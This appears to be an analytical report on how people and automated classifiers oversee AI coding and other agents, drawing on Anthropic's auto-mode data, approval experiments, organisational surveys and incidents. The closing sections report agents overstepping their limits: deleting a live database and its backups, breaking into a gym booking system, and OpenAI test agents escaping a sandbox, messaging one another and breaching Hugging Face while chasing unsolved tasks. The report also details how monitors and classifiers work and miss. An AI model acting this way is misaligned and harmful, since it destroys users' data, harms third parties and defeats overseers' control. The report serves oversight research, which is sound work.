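Some supervision doesn't require watching, because the agent stops to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This supports a looser version of the monitoring account, in which the person stays available without watching constantly. But only 11% of the agent's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. If a model misreads an order and doesn't detect the error, it will issue the wrong refund without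 asking.

The evidence for the view that oversight is a formality is stronger for individual permission prompts than for supervision as a whole. Many users have removed these prompts, often with rules much broader than they needed, but people also reject plans, redirect agents and test the resulting code. Those checks work well for catching software that does the wrong thing, but less well for catching a deleted database or a leaked password, which may leave no trace in the code the developer reviews.

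### Does autonomy lag behind capability?

The monitoring account often comes with the claim that people still give models less freedom than the models could handle, which Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". Anthropic's main argument is that the longest turns grew steadily in late 2025 and didn't jump when new models came out, as they should have if capability alone limited their length. Anthropic also cites its staff's experience, in which the success rate on hard tasks rose while interventions fell.

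The steady growth suggests that habits, trust and product design affect how long agents run, but it doesn't show how much more freedom models could safely have had. New models might also have raised turn length gradually, as users discovered what the models could do.

Anthropic says its figures for how long agents run aren't directly comparable with METR's test results. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a human would need, whereas Anthropic's is the time the agent ran. An agent might finish a five-hour human task in 20 minutes, in which case even a short turn could use all of its capability.

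A 50% success rate is also a low standard for deciding how much freedom to give an agent. A developer who can discard failed attempts might accept it, but the lamp shop couldn't let an agent issue refunds if half of them were wrong. "Could handle" therefore has to mean more than sometimes finishing the task, and for actions outside a sandbox it should include how often the agent does damage when it fails.

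The later figures give the claim some support for coding. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, developers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Waiting for approval may have been slowing these developers down, although the more productive ones may also have been the first to switch. If an overhang existed in February, the new default has probably reduced it. Any such overhang was a fragile safety margin, since Anthropic could remove part of it by changing a setting.

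### Data that would separate the two accounts

The most useful missing record is whether people interrupt an agent before or after it does harm. Suppose the lamp shop's agent is about to refund $1,400 instead of $14. The log will contain an interruption whether the clerk stops the agent before the payment goes out or an hour later, but her monitoring prevents the loss only in the first case. Counting how many harmful actions people stopped beforehand, noticed afterwards or never noticed would test the monitoring account directly.

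Anthropic may already have much of what it needs to tell whether users interrupt agents before or after a harmful action. It reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to score how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. It then used the scores to compare manual approval with auto mode. The same scores could be used to study when users interrupt, though flagged sessions from people who agreed to share their data aren't a representative sample of all sessions.

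Interruption rates for the same users with and without auto-approve would also help. If users interrupted more per minute after turning prompts off, they would probably be watching more closely. Comparing how often users refuse dangerous commands and routine ones could test the idea that approval is a formality.

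## Experiments on human approval and automated review

Experimenters can measure how often people approve dangerous actions, which usage records can't show, by planting such actions and recording whether anyone stops them. Anthropic did this in 2026 with 1,053 paid testers, who refused 13.6% of the planted commands. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 89% of the same commands. In a smaller independent experiment with fewer and more plainly worded prompts, people stopped more than half of the actions they hadn't asked for.

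### How auto mode reviews an action

Suppose the lamp shop's owner asks Claude Code to make the shop's website faster. In auto mode, the agent's actions go roughly like this:

1. Harmless operations pass without review. Reading a file changes nothing, and the owner can reverse an edit to the website's code because the project keeps earlier versions.
2. Most other actions, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, go to the classifier, a second language model. It assesses what the action would really do and whether the owner authorised it. If the agent tries to delete old orders to speed up the site, the classifier should block it, because she asked only for a faster website.
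3. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, or asks the owner.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the owner for approval.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve its actions.

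Searching for another route is also risky because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond the task. Users can also keep some decisions for themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user writes a rule that Claude Code must ask before using a particular tool, no mode will approve that tool automatically. A user could leave routine commands to the classifier and still approve every payment personally.

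### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

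The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

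If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, and it would require someone to read every prompt.

The two reviewers also tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught only six. A more careful reviewer who caught half of those 116 would raise detection to about 94%.

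Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say in its post whether the timing of the dangerous command was random.

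Still, the refusal rate of 13.6% suggests that some testers did notice the danger, since people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts in everyday use (they approve 97%). The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different groups.

The biggest weakness of the experiment is that the testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own customer database is at risk might read prompts more carefully. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a developer at work may have a deadline. Even if real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss 46%, compared with 11% for auto mode.

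The test may also have been easier for the classifier than real use. The classifier checks, among other things, whether an action fits the user's request, and a command swapped into the middle of a session may have been unrelated to the task. When a real agent oversteps, the action usually looks like part of the task.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, designed the study and published it in the post announcing auto mode as the default. The post doesn't include the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment.

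### Independent experiments on human reviewers

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background each supervise an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

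| Who decided | People | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, on every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model, which referred some actions to the person | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person, by writing rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved almost half of them. Referring a risky action to a person therefore does not reliably block it, including when auto mode returns a decision to the user.

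Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people catch more problems. But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and 18 prompts in a study of about 11 minutes would hardly tire anyone.

The rules did worst because participants mostly avoided deciding in advance. For each kind of action, such as spending money, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, which weakens this comparison.

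Yan's participants stopped about 60% of unrequested actions, but Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. One likely reason is that people are bad at watching for rare events. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while a programmer's prompt may show only a line of code.

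The two figures also measure different things. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

Better prompts might help with the wording problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and lists uninformative approval as a factor in 31 of them. Approval is uninformative because prompts show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action.

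A better display doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a takeaway order, but the cart contained two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

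Programmers in another experiment were also overconfident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

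This experiment tested how people check finished work, not how they approve actions, but it also provides evidence on how long vigilance lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after the agent's code had visibly failed the checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure makes people more careful only briefly.

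Participants also saw their results halfway through the experiment, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. This improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice.

General awareness of the risks seems to help less. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness causes carelessness, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people is enough.

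Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise approval fatigue, since auto mode is its answer to the problem. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity, another AI company, also identifies approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

Asking people to review more actions can make an agent less safe if the reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a tiring reviewer, not an experiment on people. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's detection rates and invented numbers of requests, suppose an agent makes 500 requests, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly. A reviewer who sees all 500 catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 and 5% after that, or about 0.6 in total. If a filter instead selects 20 requests that include only five of the dangerous ones, a fresh reviewer catches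 17% of those five, or about 0.9, even though the filter missed the other five.

Companies could measure this on their own staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. The lamp shop could slip a fake $1,400 refund into the clerk's queue once a week and cancel it if she approves it. This would measure how often someone with a real stake in the work misses an error.

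### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic's March 2026 results for auto mode come from real sessions by its own staff. The classifier missed about nine of 52 actions (17%) in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. It also blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary tool calls (0.4%), and Anthropic counts these blocks as false alarms.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch. The 17% can't be compared with the testers' 86%, because some of the 52 actions are in the sample because people had already caught them.

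Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A quick filter first checks each action and leans towards blocking it. On its own, this filter missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second stage then rechecks whatever the filter flagged, which cuts the false alarms to about 0.4% of ordinary calls but raises the miss rate to 17%.

Even so, most blocks could be false alarms. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), 10,000 calls would include ten dangerous ones. The classifier would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless calls. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent can try another way, but a user who sees mostly mistaken blocks may learn to overrule them.

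In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August, the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The miss rates of 17% in March and 11% in August come from different kinds of cases, so they don't show a trend. An outside test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, offers a better comparison. In that test, the classifier's miss rate on simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks beforehand, but the classifier also improved on a set it had never seen. Simulated attacks are deliberately difficult, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

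*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluation, found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to a different workload and do not consider the two results contradictory.

Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, so any miss rate depends heavily on how researchers find or invent their test cases. OpenAI tests the safety of Codex's automated reviewer partly on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. A miss rate is therefore meaningful only for a stated set of cases, and a company considering automated review would learn most from cases that resemble its own work.

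### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in the flagged sessions from May and June 2026 that a model had scored for harm. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at a severity of 7 out of 10 or more, occurred in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This severity range includes deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had a lower rate at every severity level.

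These users were working on their own projects, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the experiment. But they had chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Careful developers may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends. In that case, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. As a hypothetical example, suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and Anthropic's safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the auto mode ones. Manual approval would then have about six seriously harmful sessions and auto mode about seven, even though auto mode's percentage is lower. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often simply because they run longer. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of sessions or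 flags in either mode.

Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that nobody reviewed, since about half of Claude Code's command-line users had set up standing permissions. If so, the comparison helps in choosing a default because it shows how manual approval works in practice, but it is weaker evidence of how well people review commands when asked.

### How much growth would cancel the improvement

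At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, if agents attempted 100 dangerous actions, about 86 would get past a human reviewer and 11 would get past auto mode. If the number of attempts grew about 7.8-fold, auto mode would also let through about 86, as many as the human reviewer would have missed among the original 100. At the 17% miss rate from March, this would happen if attempts grew about 5.1-fold.

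The result depends on how good the human reviewers were to begin with. Each cell in this table gives the growth in dangerous attempts that would cancel the switch to auto mode:

| Dangerous actions that people miss | Auto mode misses 11% | Auto mode misses 17% | Auto mode misses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (Anthropic's testers) | 7.8-fold | 5.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 50% (invented) | 4.5-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
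| 20% (invented) | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold | Already worse |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every dangerous action goes through the check, whether a person or the classifier does the checking.
- The miss rates stay the same as agents change and attempt more.
- The actions that get past each reviewer do the same harm on average.
- A blocked agent doesn't cause the same harm by another route.

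The first assumption matters little for the manual baseline, because the testers caught so few commands. With no review, 100 dangerous actions would get through instead of 86. The assumption matters much more for auto mode. If 10% of dangerous actions bypassed the classifier, about 20 would get through instead of 11, and roughly 4.3-fold growth would cancel the improvement.

The second assumption is probably too generous to people. If they faced 7.8 times as many prompts, they would catch a smaller share or stop reading altogether, so harm under manual approval would grow faster than the number of attempts.

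The effect of growing agent use on safety depends on how fast dangerous attempts increase. MCP calls from ChatGPT users grew 98-fold between January and August 2026. If dangerous attempts grew that fast, they would cancel a 7.8-fold reduction in the share that gets through in about three months. They may grow more slowly than calls, because many calls only read data and newer models may attempt fewer dangerous actions per call. Growth among existing users may also be much slower. If dangerous attempts rose by 25%, in line with the rise in code changes among developers who use auto mode, about 14 would get through for every 86 that did before the switch.

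A rise in total harm also wouldn't mean that switching to auto mode was a mistake. If attempts had grown 7.8-fold under manual approval, about 670 dangerous actions would have got through instead of 86.

Anthropic would need to publish how many dangerous actions Claude attempts in two different periods before the calculation could be applied to real use. The closest figure in its post comes from Gusto, a business customer, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. That figure combines correct blocks with false alarms and covers only one period, so it can't show whether dangerous attempts are increasing.

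## Surveys of organisations that deploy agents

Surveys can cover agents from many suppliers and in many kinds of work, which no single company's logs do. But they record what managers believe or are willing to admit about their agents. In surveys from 2026, the share of organisations that give agents autonomy ranges from 2% to more than half, largely because the questions differed.

### Illumio's survey

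The security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers and published the results in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% reported that AI now decides and acts on matters that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. Few surveys cover the shift from advice to action so directly.

The 70% is a share of organisations, not of actions. The lamp shop would count the same if it stopped requiring approval for refunds under $10 as a bank that let an agent move its clients' money without approval. A yes also doesn't show whether another check replaced the approval. The shop would still answer yes if it replaced its approval step with a $50 cap on refunds.

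Respondents were more cautious about some high-stakes tasks. Only about three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work, and that figure measures willingness rather than actual practice.

On safeguards, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% claimed visibility but did not say they could audit every action. However, a firm that keeps a full record of payments but not of calendar searches should answer no to the audit question, so the 49% may understate how many firms can audit the actions that matter.

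Sixty-two percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Almost any firm that improved a control after launch could agree, and so could a firm that still has no controls. People also tend to agree with survey statements. Asking which safeguards were working on the day an agent went live would be more useful.

Illumio also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. The least common answer, given by a quarter of respondents, was explicitly defining what an agent may do. Some of the others may also have done this, since they could name only two controls.

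### Evidence of restraint

People who build agents describe tighter limits. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, collected 306 survey responses from practitioners between July and October 2025 and focused on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Of these deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. (Parts of the paper give the 68% as "fewer than" ten steps.)

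Only 60 people answered the question about steps, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be from 56% to 79%. The researchers recruited through events, an online course and professional networks rather than at random, and they advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

An agent can also do harm within ten steps. The lamp shop's agent needs only five tool calls to issue a refund and email the customer, so it could finish before anybody intervened.

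The researchers' interviews with 20 teams are better evidence of restraint, because the teams described the limits on their agents. Sixteen of the teams used workflows with steps largely set in advance. One team's agent could write bug reports for engineers but not change the live system. Another agent recommended fixes that engineers then carried out. A survey would count both systems as deployed agents, although they mostly advise.

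UK financial firms reported similar caution a year later. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly ran the survey behind *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 196 firms responded. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% of which had deployed agents.

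Most of these agents recommended actions for people to decide on and carry out. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2% of respondents, or about two firms, had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Even including planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

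These firms were answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to sound careful. The share of firms using a type of agent can also understate that type's share of activity. The ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, so the gap could be large if either of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents is among them.

ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, studied companies in India. Financial Express reports that 54% of enterprises were deploying agents and 11% used autonomous workflows, while 22% had processes for tests, audits and risk assessments. The newspaper doesn't give the sample size, the date or the wording of the questions.

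The gap between 54% and 22% suggests a shortage of safeguards, but the published percentages don't show how serious it is. Twice as many firms had these processes as had autonomous workflows, so the firms with autonomous workflows could all be among the 22%, or none of them could be. The shortage would be much more serious if none were.

### What counts as autonomy

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with the Bank of England's figure of 2%.

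Different samples may explain part of the gap, but the wording of the questions probably explains more. Suppose a bank's agent plans its own research but asks a person before it contacts a client. The agent has some autonomy but not broad autonomy, so the bank could truthfully answer yes to one survey and no to the other.

Survey results for security teams differ in much the same way. Ivanti's *Adopting Agentic AI is a Priority for 87% of Security Teams* (2026) reports that 77% of security professionals had "some level of comfort" with letting agents act without human review. When the security company Darktrace asked security teams how much autonomy AI currently had in their operations, only 14% said it could act independently, while 70% let it act with human approval and 13% let it only recommend actions.

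The two results are compatible because a person might be comfortable with an agent closing duplicate alerts and still require approval for everything else. Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) found a similar gap among 100 security chiefs. Of these, 84% agreed that agents should do the first level of security monitoring, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully.

Darktrace's question is the most useful of these because its answers separate AI that advises, AI that acts with approval and AI that acts alone. In its survey, 84% of security teams have AI that acts, and most of those teams require approval first. The survey can't show how carefully people review actions before approving them, and Claude Code's users approved nearly every approval prompt.

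### Confidence and practice

Organisations also give more reassuring answers to broad questions about safeguards than to specific ones. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 33% gave agents the minimum access for their work, and 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it attempted an action.

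A January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals found that 57% had moderate or high confidence that their agents' access was appropriately limited (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*, 2026), while 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary (ITPro, *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*). If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% gave both answers. Some may have been thinking of their own agents when they answered the first question and of agents in general when they answered the second.

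Many respondents may not know what their agents do. In that survey, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, so their IT managers have little basis for saying how often agents act without approval. Developers can also create standing permissions that their managers never see.

ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people in auditing, security, privacy and related jobs, and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Some of them probably have colleagues who do know, so their answers don't always mean that their organisations lack a safeguard.

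Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* describes a survey of over 300 security professionals in which the credentials that agents use were among the assets least likely to have dedicated controls. This finding is also ambiguous, because respondents most often relied on general security tools, which may already protect some of those credentials.

### Who answered and who paid

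Many of these surveys come from companies that sell products to address the problem they measure. *Rubrik survey warns of AI agents outpacing security* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Rubrik's finding that 86% of IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year. Rubrik sells a product that enforces guardrails on agents and undoes their mistakes. It also supported an Economist Enterprise study of 804 executives. All of their organisations already had agents running, so the study's percentages can't describe companies in general.

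The 86% is also a forecast, and managers' forecasts about AI can be far off. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that the share of respondents in the 2025 survey who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported a decline a year later.

Security companies publish findings of caution as well as alarming ones about rapid adoption. Apono, which sells access controls, found that most security leaders were slowing their agent projects because of the risks, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*. This finding also suits Apono, since it can offer its products as a way to get the projects moving again. Sponsorship may influence which questions a survey includes more than whether the answers suggest recklessness or caution.

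| Survey | Who answered | Date | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Published October 2026 | Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems |
| Pan and colleagues | 60 builders of agents, for the question on steps | July to October 2025 | University and industry researchers, with gifts from companies including Amazon and Google |
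| Bank of England and FCA | 105 UK financial firms, for the detailed findings | Published October 2026 | The two regulators |
| ServiceNow, India | Not stated by the newspaper | Not stated by the newspaper | ServiceNow, which sells workflow software |
| Cloud Security Alliance, on agents' access | 228 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Commissioned by Aembit, which sells access controls for agents |
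| Ivanti | More than 1,200 security professionals | Published February 2026 | Ivanti, which sells IT and security software |
| Rubrik | More than 1,600 IT and security leaders | Published April 2026 | Rubrik, which sells controls for agents |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people at all levels of organisations | May to June 2026 | McKinsey, which advises companies on AI |

Survey answers also depend on the respondents' jobs. Security staff hear about the agents that cause trouble, while the builders in the study by Pan and colleagues described systems good enough to deploy, so the two groups could describe the same company differently.

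### Asking the same question twice

Illumio's question about "a year ago" relies on respondents' memory, and some may not have worked at the same company then. It also records only whether firms dropped approval requirements, not whether they restored any. Suppose 70 out of 100 firms stopped requiring approval for one kind of action, and a hypothetical 60 of those firms restored it for another kind after a serious mistake. The survey would report 70%, the same as if no firm had restored approval. Asking firms each year which actions an agent may take without approval would capture both changes and show each firm's starting point.

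McKinsey surveyed organisations' use of agents in both 2025 and 2026. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling agents in one or more functions rose from 27% to 40%, while among smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. The 2026 survey defined agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps autonomously, which leaves less room for confusion than an undefined term.

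This is better evidence of a change than Illumio's 70%, but the change is in adoption. A company can scale agents without giving up much control, for example by giving 5,000 employees an agent and making them approve every action. Answers from a few large economies also have a strong effect on the result, because McKinsey weights responses by each country's contribution to global GDP, as IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes.

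Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals and found that 37% of organisations had a formal policy for deploying AI securely, down eight percentage points from the year before, according to BetaNews' *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks*. Few firms are likely to have dropped such a policy, so a different mix of respondents may explain much of the fall. A written policy also doesn't constrain an agent's actions unless somebody enforces it.

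The Bank of England and the FCA come closest to tracking autonomy itself. In their 2024 survey, 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms rather than of AI uses and covers only agents, so the two figures don't show whether autonomy has changed. The share of firms using AI rose from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) to 86% in 2026, but the respondents and the scope of the questions also changed, which may explain part of the rise.

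None of these surveys has comparable figures from two dates on both how much authority organisations give agents and how they check its use. The two UK regulators could produce such figures for finance by asking the same firms the same questions again. They would need to ask which actions agents may complete alone, and which of those anybody reviews before they take effect.

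## Reports of agents exceeding their authority

Unlike surveys and usage figures, incident reports can show which check should have stopped a particular action and why it didn't. In the best-documented cases of 2026, the most useful check was often missing or switched off. Several of the affected organisations learned what had happened only because an AI company told them.

Some of these agents were doing ordinary work for customers or staff. AI companies were testing or training the others, often with safeguards switched off. The two groups should be considered separately, because a failure in a test without safeguards is weak evidence about the products people use.

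### Agents in ordinary use

PocketOS runs a platform for managing rentals. In April 2026, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the company's live database and all of its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, a code editor. The outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, also lists "significant data loss", which suggests that the company couldn't recover all of its data. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so some details may be unreliable.

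The agent evidently had access to both the database and the backups, and it is hard to think of a routine task that needs permission to delete both. Tighter permissions would therefore have been the obvious guardrail. Watching the agent would have been useless, since nobody can read, understand and stop a command within nine seconds. An approval prompt might have helped, but only if the person answering it had noticed the danger, and most of Anthropic's paid testers didn't. Backups the agent couldn't access would have limited the damage even if every other check had failed.

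Anadolu describes a smaller case from Australia, where a man reportedly used an agent to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. He could give the agent only the authority he had as a customer. The agent broke into the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation to move the man up the waiting list. Anadolu doesn't report who noticed or whether the other customer got the place back.

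An approval prompt would have been a poor safeguard here, even with an attentive user, because the man who saw it would have stood to gain at the expense of another customer, who would never have seen it. The gym needed a booking system that prevents one customer from cancelling another's place, whether the request comes from a person or an agent.

Anthropic says that auto mode stopped three actions during its own staff's work:

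- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next.
- In a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.
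- A user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

The first action resembles incidents, reported by ITWeb, in which coding agents uploaded internal screenshots to GitHub. The second resembles the PocketOS deletion. Auto mode reviews an action before it runs, so the action's speed doesn't matter. But Anthropic chose these examples for a post promoting auto mode. The company doesn't list harmful actions that auto mode let through, although its own tests show that auto mode misses some.

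### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened inside the company.

The agents were supposed to find and exploit flaws in software inside an isolated environment. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents looked for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. Many already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly expected the scoring system to reject it.

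The main events were these:

- **26 May:** An agent reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be closed. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access and agents leaving messages for one another.
- **4 to 8 July:** The agents' activity brought down an internal software service. OpenAI's security staff blocked one route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet.
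- **11 July:** The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut off their access, as Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recounts.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI led to an investigation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and notified Hugging Face. It disclosed its involvement the next day.

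Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its live systems about two days after it began and six days before OpenAI's own alert. Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

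The alert came 54 days after the first internet access, although part of OpenAI had seen the warning signs within days. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They treated the outage as a security problem to patch and restarted the tests.

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but it failed because the agents found flaws in it that nobody had known about. OpenAI's automated monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not these tests. Its automated reviewer for agents' actions wasn't running either.

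OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That result probably overstates how well the monitors would detect a new incident, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying this one. An alert also helps only if somebody stops the agents, and the warning signs in May hadn't led anyone to do so.

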